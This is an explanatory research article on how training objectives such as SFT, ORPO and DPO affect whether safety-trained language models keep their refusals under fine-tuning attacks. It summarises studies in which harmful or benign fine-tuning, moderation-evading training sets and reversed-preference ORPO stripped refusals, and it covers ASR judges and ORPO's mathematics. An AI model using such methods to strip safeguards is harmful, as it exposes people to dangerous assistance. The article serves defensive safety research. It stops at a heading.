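# Supervised fine-tuning with a contrastive preference term, and its resistance to fine-tuning attacks

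## What is a fine-tuning attack, and what could a training objective do about it?

A fine-tuning attack changes how a language model behaves by training it further, usually so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The attacker uses the same basic method as the developer who trained the model to refuse. Each picks a loss function (also called a training objective), which is a formula that scores the model's current behaviour, and adjusts the model to lower the score. Researchers have therefore asked whether some loss functions produce refusals that are harder to remove. One family of candidates combines imitation of good answers with an explicit penalty on bad ones.

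### From token probabilities to refusals

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, describes the procedure: the model works with tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Repeating the prediction produces an answer, one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

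$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36, the product of the three. But an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-likelihood, which replaces the product with a sum. For the three-token answer it is about −1.02, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

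Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a trained model and a set of prompts with model answers, and raises the log-likelihood of those answers. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula contains no bad answers. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising one lowers others, but the loss does not specify which.

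A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such data a proxy signal, because people can compare two answers even though nobody can write down precisely what people want from one. In safety training, the prompt might be a dangerous request, the chosen answer a refusal and the rejected answer one that complies. A contrastive term in the loss rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such a term alone, while odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds one to the SFT loss.

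Developers usually train a model to be safe after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. Pretraining rewards whatever text is likely to come next, and a likely continuation of a dangerous question may well be an answer to it. Developers show the model which instructions to decline only later, when they train it to follow instructions. A refusal is a string of tokens, like any other answer. Safety training makes it probable after certain prompts, and further training can make it improbable again.

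The further training used in a fine-tuning attack now takes fewer computing resources, in part because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices beside each one, whose product it adds to the original. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The result is a small add-on file that anyone can share or merge into the model.

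### Prompts and weights

An attacker can get a model to answer a forbidden request through a jailbreak prompt or harmful fine-tuning. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make the model answer where it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a fictional scene. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model answers dangerous requests even when the user asks plainly. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts something as a fine-tuning attack only if the change in behaviour comes from an update to the model's parameters.

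Anyone who can download a model's weights can carry out the second kind of attack. So can a customer of a fine-tuning service, where the vendor keeps the weights, trains the model on data the customer uploads, and gives the customer access to the result. The customer typically controls little besides the data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDD* that someone with a downloaded copy can use any data and any loss function, with no restrictions on the training process. A vendor can filter uploads or intervene during training, which is when the defence in *Surgery* (2026) operates. Any protection for open weights has to be in the model before release.

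Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in October 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies rated 5. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the models to refuse, but fine-tuning on no more than a hundred harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2.

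Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with no harmful content or bad intent, weakened refusals. This finding matters as much as their first for the choice of a training objective. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used public dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second dataset, Dolly, produced somewhat smaller rises. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict directly with training for caution, but they don't decide between these explanations.

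Mixing safety examples into the customer's data helped only partly. Adding a hundred refusals to a hundred harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. Screening the uploads was less effective, because Qi and colleagues were able to write a training set that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged. Fine-tuning on that set removed refusals almost as thoroughly as fine-tuning on the openly harmful one.

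Newer models are also vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks against 21 open-weight models, including some that other researchers had hardened. Every model became broadly compliant with harmful requests under at least one attack, with its general abilities mostly intact. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness.

### Four tests called robustness

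A contrastive term might help in more than one way. A developer who uses it to train refusals makes the harmful answer less likely as well as making the refusal more likely, so an attacker may have to change the model more. A customer who uses it for ordinary fine-tuning could keep training the model on safety while it learns the new task. But an attacker can also use the term with the preferences reversed. The literature calls results from all these situations "robustness", although they come from different tests.

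1. Train refusals with the objective, then try jailbreak prompts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did this with three pretrained models that had no prior safety training, giving each one SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning, or ORPO.
2. Use the objective for benign fine-tuning of a model that already refuses, then try jailbreak prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six objectives this way on tasks such as school mathematics and legal reasoning.
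3. Train refusals with the objective, then apply harmful fine-tuning. This is the setting of Chen and colleagues, whose attacker has the weights and a free hand.
4. Let the attacker use the objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, took four safety-trained chat models and asked which of six fine-tuning methods removed their refusals most effectively.

Success in one of these tests does not imply success in another. The attacker searches over inputs to a fixed model in the first test and over changes to the model in the third. For example, Llama-2 in the 2023 experiments refused nearly every harmful instruction, but lost most of that behaviour after a very short training run. A method may well block known ways of getting a harmful answer without removing the model's ability to produce one, and a little training can then undo the block.

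Resistance to benign fine-tuning also doesn't reliably predict resistance to malicious fine-tuning. *TamperBench* tested a model hardened with CRL, a method that reshapes internal representations. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the hardened model averaged 0.26 after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the same model without CRL. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

ORPO has been effective both for defending models and for attacking them. Models trained with it resisted jailbreak prompts better than those trained with plain SFT in experiments by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, and had the lowest attack success at the larger training budgets in experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found ORPO the most effective method for removing refusals. These results are compatible because a loss that is good at separating two answers will separate them whichever one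 is labelled "chosen".

### Counting successful attacks

Most of these experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. A lower ASR is safer. The rate depends on a judge, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

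The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases: any reply that contains none of them counts as a success. This goes wrong when a model neither refuses nor helps. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, and proposed grading the usefulness of the reply instead. In the rubric version of their StrongREJECT method, a judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

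$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is entirely vague and unconvincing. A reply rated 4 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.75. Some researchers count every reply above 0.5 as a success. Others average the scores, as *TamperBench* does, and an average of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of requests got an answer.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same eight attacks with three judges. Translating requests into languages with little training data had an ASR of 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model following the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

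The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If a request counts as answered when any of $K$ independent tries succeeds, and each try succeeds with probability $p$, the request is answered with probability $1 - (1 - p)^K$. If $p$ is 1%, this probability is about 60% after ninety tries, even though the model is no more likely to answer on any single try.

Judge models also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier identified 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless by the human labels. Three small general-purpose chat models identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, though the wording of their instructions may partly explain these results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected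 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found that specialised judges, including Meta's LlamaGuard-3, did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard to classify because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easier plain refusals.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used LlamaGuard-3 as the judge for their ASR. Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of three models, including LlamaGuard-3, and found 0.84 agreement with human annotators on a sample. The ASRs in these papers are therefore not comparable with one another. Comparisons between objectives within a single paper are more reliable, since the same judge scores every model. They are still somewhat uncertain, because different objectives can leave models with different answering styles, and Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy varied with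 the model that wrote the reply.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used 250 such prompts from a test set called XSTest and counted refusals by matching phrases. A high ASR after an attack can also mislead, because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but can carry out few of them. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without regard to ability, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. For their main results, they therefore counted only attacks that reduced a model's score on that test by at most a tenth of its original value.

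## How does ORPO penalise bad answers during supervised fine-tuning?

ORPO adds a contrastive term to the SFT loss. The term is large when the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, and it shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced the method in *ORPO* after finding that training on good answers alone can make bad answers more probable too.

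### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The SFT loss, also called cross-entropy, affects the rejected answer only indirectly. If the chosen answer is a refusal that begins with "I" and the rejected one is a harmful answer that begins with "Sure", training on the refusal makes "Sure" less likely as the first token. After the two answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow text that isn't in the chosen answer. Their probabilities then change only because the same weights produce both answers, and they can go up or down.

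Hong and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how fine-tuning on good answers changes the probability of bad ones. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people picked the better of two answers. For each batch, they also recorded the log-probability of the rejected answers, which they did not train on. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation, because fine-tuning taught the model to produce dialogue and the rejected answers are also dialogue.

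The pilot used one small model and one dataset, and two replies to the same message have a lot in common. A short refusal and a detailed harmful answer have less in common, so the probability of bad answers might rise less in safety training, or not at all. It may also change direction during a run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes confidence curves in supervised fine-tuning that rise and then fall, or the reverse, with turning points that differ between types of answer. The pilot therefore supports only the claim that supervised fine-tuning does not reliably lower the probability of bad answers and can raise it.

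### An earlier penalty on unwanted tokens

ORPO's direct forerunner dealt with repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied why language models get stuck in loops. When their model always wrote the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They concluded that the likelihood objective itself was a main cause, and added a second term to it. For a set $\mathcal{C}$ of unwanted tokens at position $t$, the loss becomes

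$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first part is ordinary likelihood training on the correct token $x_t$, and the second is the unlikelihood term, weighted by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token adds 0.01 to the loss if its probability is 1%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 4.6 if it is 99%. Welleck and colleagues treated every token in the preceding text as unwanted, except the correct one. In a second version, they let the model write continuations and penalised the tokens that formed repeated sequences. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced repetition.

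A model computes a score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores. If a single unwanted token has probability $q$, likelihood training pushes its score down with strength $q$, and the unlikelihood term increases this to $(1+\alpha)q$. The extra push is therefore weak when the token is already unlikely. When $q$ is high enough (above one half for $\alpha = 1$), the combined loss raises the score of every token except the unwanted one.

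Unlikelihood training needs a list of unwanted tokens, which is easy to compile for repetition but not for harmful content, because whether a token is unwanted depends on the prompt. For example, "Sure" is a bad start to an answer about making a weapon but a good start to one about baking bread. Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty that needs no list and adapts to each prompt, so they used preference pairs, in which each prompt comes with its own rejected answer.

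### Building the loss

The first ingredient is the log-likelihood of an answer divided by its number of tokens, $m$:

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The capital $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the three-token answer with a raw probability of 0.36, $P$ is 0.71. For the 200-token answer, where each token has probability 0.9, $P$ is 0.9.

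The second ingredient is the odds, familiar from betting:

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

A $P$ of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a $P$ of 0.9 gives odds of 9. Because $P$ is averaged over tokens, it is better to think of it as a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model predicts a typical token of the answer. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the averaged quantity is no longer strictly a probability. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ to mean that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the answer than not to generate it, which would be right for a raw probability but isn't right for this average. The 200-token answer has odds of 9, yet the model would produce exactly that answer about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

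Without the averaging, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference, because the raw probability of a long answer is so small that $1 - p$ is practically 1. The contrastive term would also stop responding to small changes. For example, two answers of 200 tokens with average log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −1.0 have total log-likelihoods of −100 and −200. A gap of 100 in favour of the chosen answer would reduce the penalty to almost zero, while the same gap in the other direction would give a penalty of about 100. Averaging reduces the gap to 0.5, which gives a moderate penalty.

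This averaging, which researchers call length normalisation, is also meant to reduce wordiness. Models trained with DPO can write answers much longer than either answer in the training pairs, and *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) discusses length normalisation as a remedy. Dividing by length scales down the gradient of a long answer. In the paper's tests, a length-normalised version of DPO consistently produced shorter answers than the standard version.

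ORPO then compares the chosen answer $y_w$ with the rejected answer $y_l$ through the ratio of their odds:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

The ratio is 1 when the two answers have the same $P$ and above 1 when the chosen one leads. The penalty is the negative log-sigmoid of its logarithm, where the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

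$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{OR}}\right)$$

The right-hand form makes the behaviour easy to read. The penalty is 0.69 when the answers tie, approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows, and rises without limit as the rejected answer's lead grows. The full loss adds the penalty to the supervised term with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

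Hong and colleagues average the supervised term over tokens too, so here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues rewrote the penalty in a way that shows its link to unlikelihood training. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the averaged probabilities of the two answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w \;-\; \log(1 - P_l) \;+\; \log\bigl[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\bigr]$$

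The first part is the supervised loss again. The second is the unlikelihood term of Welleck and colleagues, applied to a whole answer instead of a token. On their own, these two parts would push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down regardless of the gap between them, and a related method called ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) uses only these two parts. The last part makes ORPO compare the two answers, so the pressure on both fades once the chosen one is far enough ahead, even if the rejected one is still fairly probable.

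### The gradient

Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what ORPO does at each step. Let $z = \log \text{OR}$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, which equals $-1/(1+\text{OR})$. To get from $z$ to the weights, write the log-odds as $\log P - \log(1-P)$. When $\log P$ changes by a small amount, $P$ changes by $P$ times that amount, and the log-odds change by

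$$1 + \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{1-P}$$

times that amount. Applying this to both answers gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}}_{\delta}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right]$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the minus sign in front means that each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The March 2024 version of the ORPO paper omits this sign because its derivation starts from $\log\sigma$ instead of $-\log\sigma$. Gradient descent using the printed formula would train the model to prefer the rejected answer. The error would not affect an ordinary training run, because software computes the gradient directly from the loss. In the paper's experiments, the log odds ratio rose as intended.

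The factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how wrong the model's current ranking is. It is one half when the two answers have equal odds, close to 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds, and close to 0 when the chosen answer has much higher odds. Hong and colleagues say it speeds up updates when the model is more likely to generate the rejected answer.

The other factor, $1/(1-P)$, strengthens the push on an answer that is already probable. It is 1.1 at $P = 0.1$, 2 at $P = 0.5$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. Among rejected answers, ORPO therefore pushes hardest on those the model predicts well, rather than those it hardly ever gives. The March 2024 text mistakenly places the amplification at low likelihoods, but the later conference version corrects this.

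For the chosen answer, the two factors partly cancel. Their product simplifies to

$$\frac{\delta}{1-P_w} = \frac{P_l}{P_w + P_l - 2P_wP_l}$$

As $P_w$ approaches 1, the coefficient on the chosen answer approaches the odds of the rejected answer, so it stays finite. No similar cancellation occurs for the rejected answer, so its coefficient grows without limit as $P_l$ approaches 1. But the gradient of $\log P_l$ shrinks when every token is nearly certain, which offsets the growth.

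### A worked example

Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected one −1.0. Then $P_w = e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and $P_l = e^{-1} = 0.368$. The odds are 0.607/0.393 = 1.54 and 0.368/0.632 = 0.58, which gives an odds ratio of 2.65. The penalty is $\log(1 + 1/2.65) = 0.32$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 0.032 to a supervised loss of 0.5.

For the gradient, $\delta = 1/3.65 = 0.274$. Dividing $\delta$ by $1 - P_w$ gives 0.70 for the chosen answer, and dividing it by $1 - P_l$ gives 0.43 for the rejected one. Multiplying these values by $\lambda$ gives the size of the coefficient on the gradient of each answer's average log-likelihood. The contrastive term pushes the chosen answer up with a coefficient of about 0.07 and the rejected answer down with one of about 0.04. The supervised term pushes the chosen answer up with a coefficient of 1.

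The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, again with $\lambda = 0.1$. The supervised push on the chosen answer is 1 in every row.

| Chosen (avg. log-likelihood) | Rejected (avg. log-likelihood) | Odds ratio | Penalty before weighting | Contrastive push up on chosen | Contrastive push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.115 | 0.184 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
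| −0.5 | −1.0 | 2.65 | 0.32 | 0.070 | 0.043 |
| −0.5 | −3.0 | 29.4 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

When the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, the contrastive term mostly lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Once the chosen answer leads, the term mostly raises the probability of the chosen answer further. When the lead is wide, the loss is nearly the same as in plain supervised fine-tuning. At this weight, the supervised term dominates in every row, including the first.

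The imbalance is even larger per token, because refusals are often short and harmful answers long. If the refusal in the third row has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 200, the total push of 1.07 on the refusal is about 0.05 per token, while the push of 0.043 on the harmful answer is about 0.0002 per token.

Averaging also affects how the penalty is spread across a harmful answer. Whether a model refuses can depend on its first few words. If training cuts the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.05%, the model will almost never start that answer. Over 200 tokens, however, this lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.035, and the penalty in the worked example falls from 0.320 to 0.306. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the rest of the answer almost as strongly as before. That could help against an attacker who gets the model past the opening,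 because the model would also have become less likely to continue. But the odds ratio can also improve through many small changes late in the answer while the opening remains quite probable.

### Why odds instead of probabilities?

A simpler penalty would use the probability ratio $P_w/P_l$ instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected answers too strongly when a model is learning the domain and the preferences at the same time, because the two answers' probabilities would have to be further apart before the penalty became small.

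*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* compares the log probability ratio with the log odds ratio on 50,000 pairs of probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The log odds ratio has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 against 1.4 for the log probability ratio. The same pair of probabilities therefore usually produces a larger number when expressed in odds, so a smaller gap between the two answers' probabilities is enough to make the loss low.

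If the chosen answer in the worked example stays at −0.5 and training continues until the unweighted penalty falls to 0.1, the rejected answer has to fall from −1.0 to about −2.0 with odds, or to about −2.8 with a plain probability ratio. Methods based on probability ratios often multiply the log-ratio by a factor $\beta$ below 1, which widens the required gap. With $\beta = 0.2$, one of the values Hong and colleagues plotted, the rejected answer would have to fall to about −11.8.

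Hong and colleagues also trained models with both versions on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, or a typical token probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. They worry that suppressing rejected answers so strongly could degrade the model's text in general, since those answers consist largely of ordinary words and grammar.

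This experiment shows that the two ratios behave differently with identical training settings. It doesn't show that odds are necessary, because the two ratios are on different scales and a fair comparison would tune each separately. The analysis by Zhao and colleagues suggests that scale accounts for much of the difference. They proved that, when the chosen answer leads, ORPO's penalty is at most

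$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\log P_w - \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

and that the two are nearly equal when the lead is small. In the worked example, this bound is 0.37 and the actual penalty is 0.32. The expression is a length-normalised probability ratio with a multiplier of $1/(1-P_l)$. Odds therefore act much like a setting of $\beta$ that varies by prompt. The multiplier is 10 for a rejected answer with $P_l = 0.9$ and only 1.1 for one with $P_l = 0.1$, so the distinctive effect of odds largely disappears once the rejected answer is improbable.

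Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the question more broadly by giving several preference methods the same preliminary supervised stage, adding an adjustable factor $\beta$ to those that lacked one, and tuning each method. Whether a method used odds or a ratio to a reference model then made little difference to its results on instruction-following and mathematics. It mattered more whether the method compared the two answers directly, as ORPO does, or treated each one separately, as ASFT does. Hong and colleagues were defending odds for a single stage in which the model is still learning the domain, so these experiments do not quite test their claim. But the results give little reason to expect the odds themselves, rather than the comparison within each pair, to make a model's safety training unusually strong.

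### What the weight changes

Hong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral, three open models with between 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. They say a minor penalty is enough for preference training. To test the effect of $\lambda$, they trained Mistral on UltraFeedback with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and tracked the average log-probabilities.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chosen and rejected answers stayed close in probability. The rejected answers did not become less probable, and the penalty shrank because the chosen answers became more probable. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable, but the rejected answers did so faster. This is an instance of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability even as its lead over the rejected answer grows.

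A rough calculation explains the result at $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose that raising the chosen answer by one unit also raises the rejected answer by $r$ units, because the two share vocabulary, style and weights, and that a direct push of strength 1 on the rejected answer moves it by one unit. In the worked example, a small training step then changes the rejected answer in proportion to $1.07r - 0.043$, so the rejected answer becomes less probable only if $r$ is below about 0.04. At $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients are 1.70 and 0.43, and the threshold rises to about 0.26. In the pilot study, rejected answers rose along with the chosen ones, which suggests that $r$ is often well above 0.04.

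The same calculation can't explain why the chosen answers fell at $\lambda = 1$, because even with complete spillover, an upward push of 1.70 outweighs a downward push of 0.43. Training on thousands of pairs involves interactions that a calculation for one pair leaves out. For example, a rejected answer to one prompt may resemble a chosen answer to another. The outcome also varies with the model and the data. When OPT-350M was trained on HH-RLHF at $\lambda = 1$, the rejected answers fell while the chosen ones rose about as much as under supervised fine-tuning alone. Hong and colleagues present that run as evidence that ORPO preserves what supervised fine-tuning teaches, but in their Mistral run at the same weight, the chosen answers fell.

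In safety training with a low weight, a model can learn to prefer a refusal by a clear margin without lowering the probability of the harmful answer. That preference may be enough in normal use, but someone who later trained the refusal away would find the harmful answer about as accessible as it was before safety training. A higher weight makes a fall in the harmful answer's probability more likely, although Hong and colleagues measured this on general preference data and not on refusals.

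A higher weight also changes which tasks the model does well on. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks graded by GPT-4, Mistral trained with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than with 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions tend to have definite answers. It did better on role play, the humanities, and science and technology. Hong and colleagues infer that the larger weight makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen answers in its training data, and say the best value depends on the model and its purpose. *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which trains a small model on reasoning from a larger one, uses $\lambda = 1$ to suppress incorrect reasoning. It describes 0.1 as suitable for adjusting a model slightly towards human preferences.

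The name "beta" has two meanings, so comparing weights across papers requires some care. In the example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for the widely used training library TRL, "beta" is the weight $\lambda$ and is set to 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues use $\beta$ for a number that multiplies the log odds ratio inside the sigmoid. The weight $\lambda$ scales the contrastive push by the same factor throughout training. A $\beta$ below 1 also weakens the initial push, but keeps it going until the chosen answer has a larger lead. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that tuning $\beta$ improved ORPO, which originally fixed it at 1.

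A developer can tell from the training logs which of the outcomes has occurred. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library logs the log odds ratio, the supervised loss, and the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, both multiplied by "beta". In the worked example, these four values would be 0.97, 0.5, −0.05 and −0.1. A rising log odds ratio shows only that the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is widening. The developer has to check the rejected log-probabilities to see whether the model has become less likely to produce the bad answers.

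## What does a supervised term add to a purely contrastive loss?

Unlike ORPO, DPO only compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so its loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. In one experiment, this made two chat models refuse dangerous requests less often after training meant only to teach refusal. Adding a supervised term counteracts the drop in probability. How well it works depends on the term's weight, whether the loss averages it over tokens, and the training pairs.

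### Where the DPO loss comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$ that should be higher for answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from its starting point:

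$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

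$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales up those of high-reward answers. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model:

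$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss:

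$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can minimise the DPO loss directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, while ORPO averages it over tokens.

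The loss measures how much the difference in log-likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers has changed relative to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69, whichever answer is more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair falls to 0.1 once the chosen answer's log-likelihood has risen by 22.5 units relative to the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer started 30 units behind, it is still 7.5 units behind at that point, so the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

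$\beta$ determines how much the model must change to reach a given loss. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gain of 4.5 units is enough to bring the loss down to 0.1. A larger $\beta$ requires a smaller gain, so it keeps the model closer to the reference, as it did in the original RLHF problem. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), which applies DPO to mathematical reasoning, reports that a larger $\beta$ made training more stable but could limit performance.

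DPO relies on supervised fine-tuning only before the DPO stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model that has already been fine-tuned this way. If none is available, they make a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. During the DPO stage, no part of the loss maintains the probability of the chosen answers.

### The loss sees only the gap

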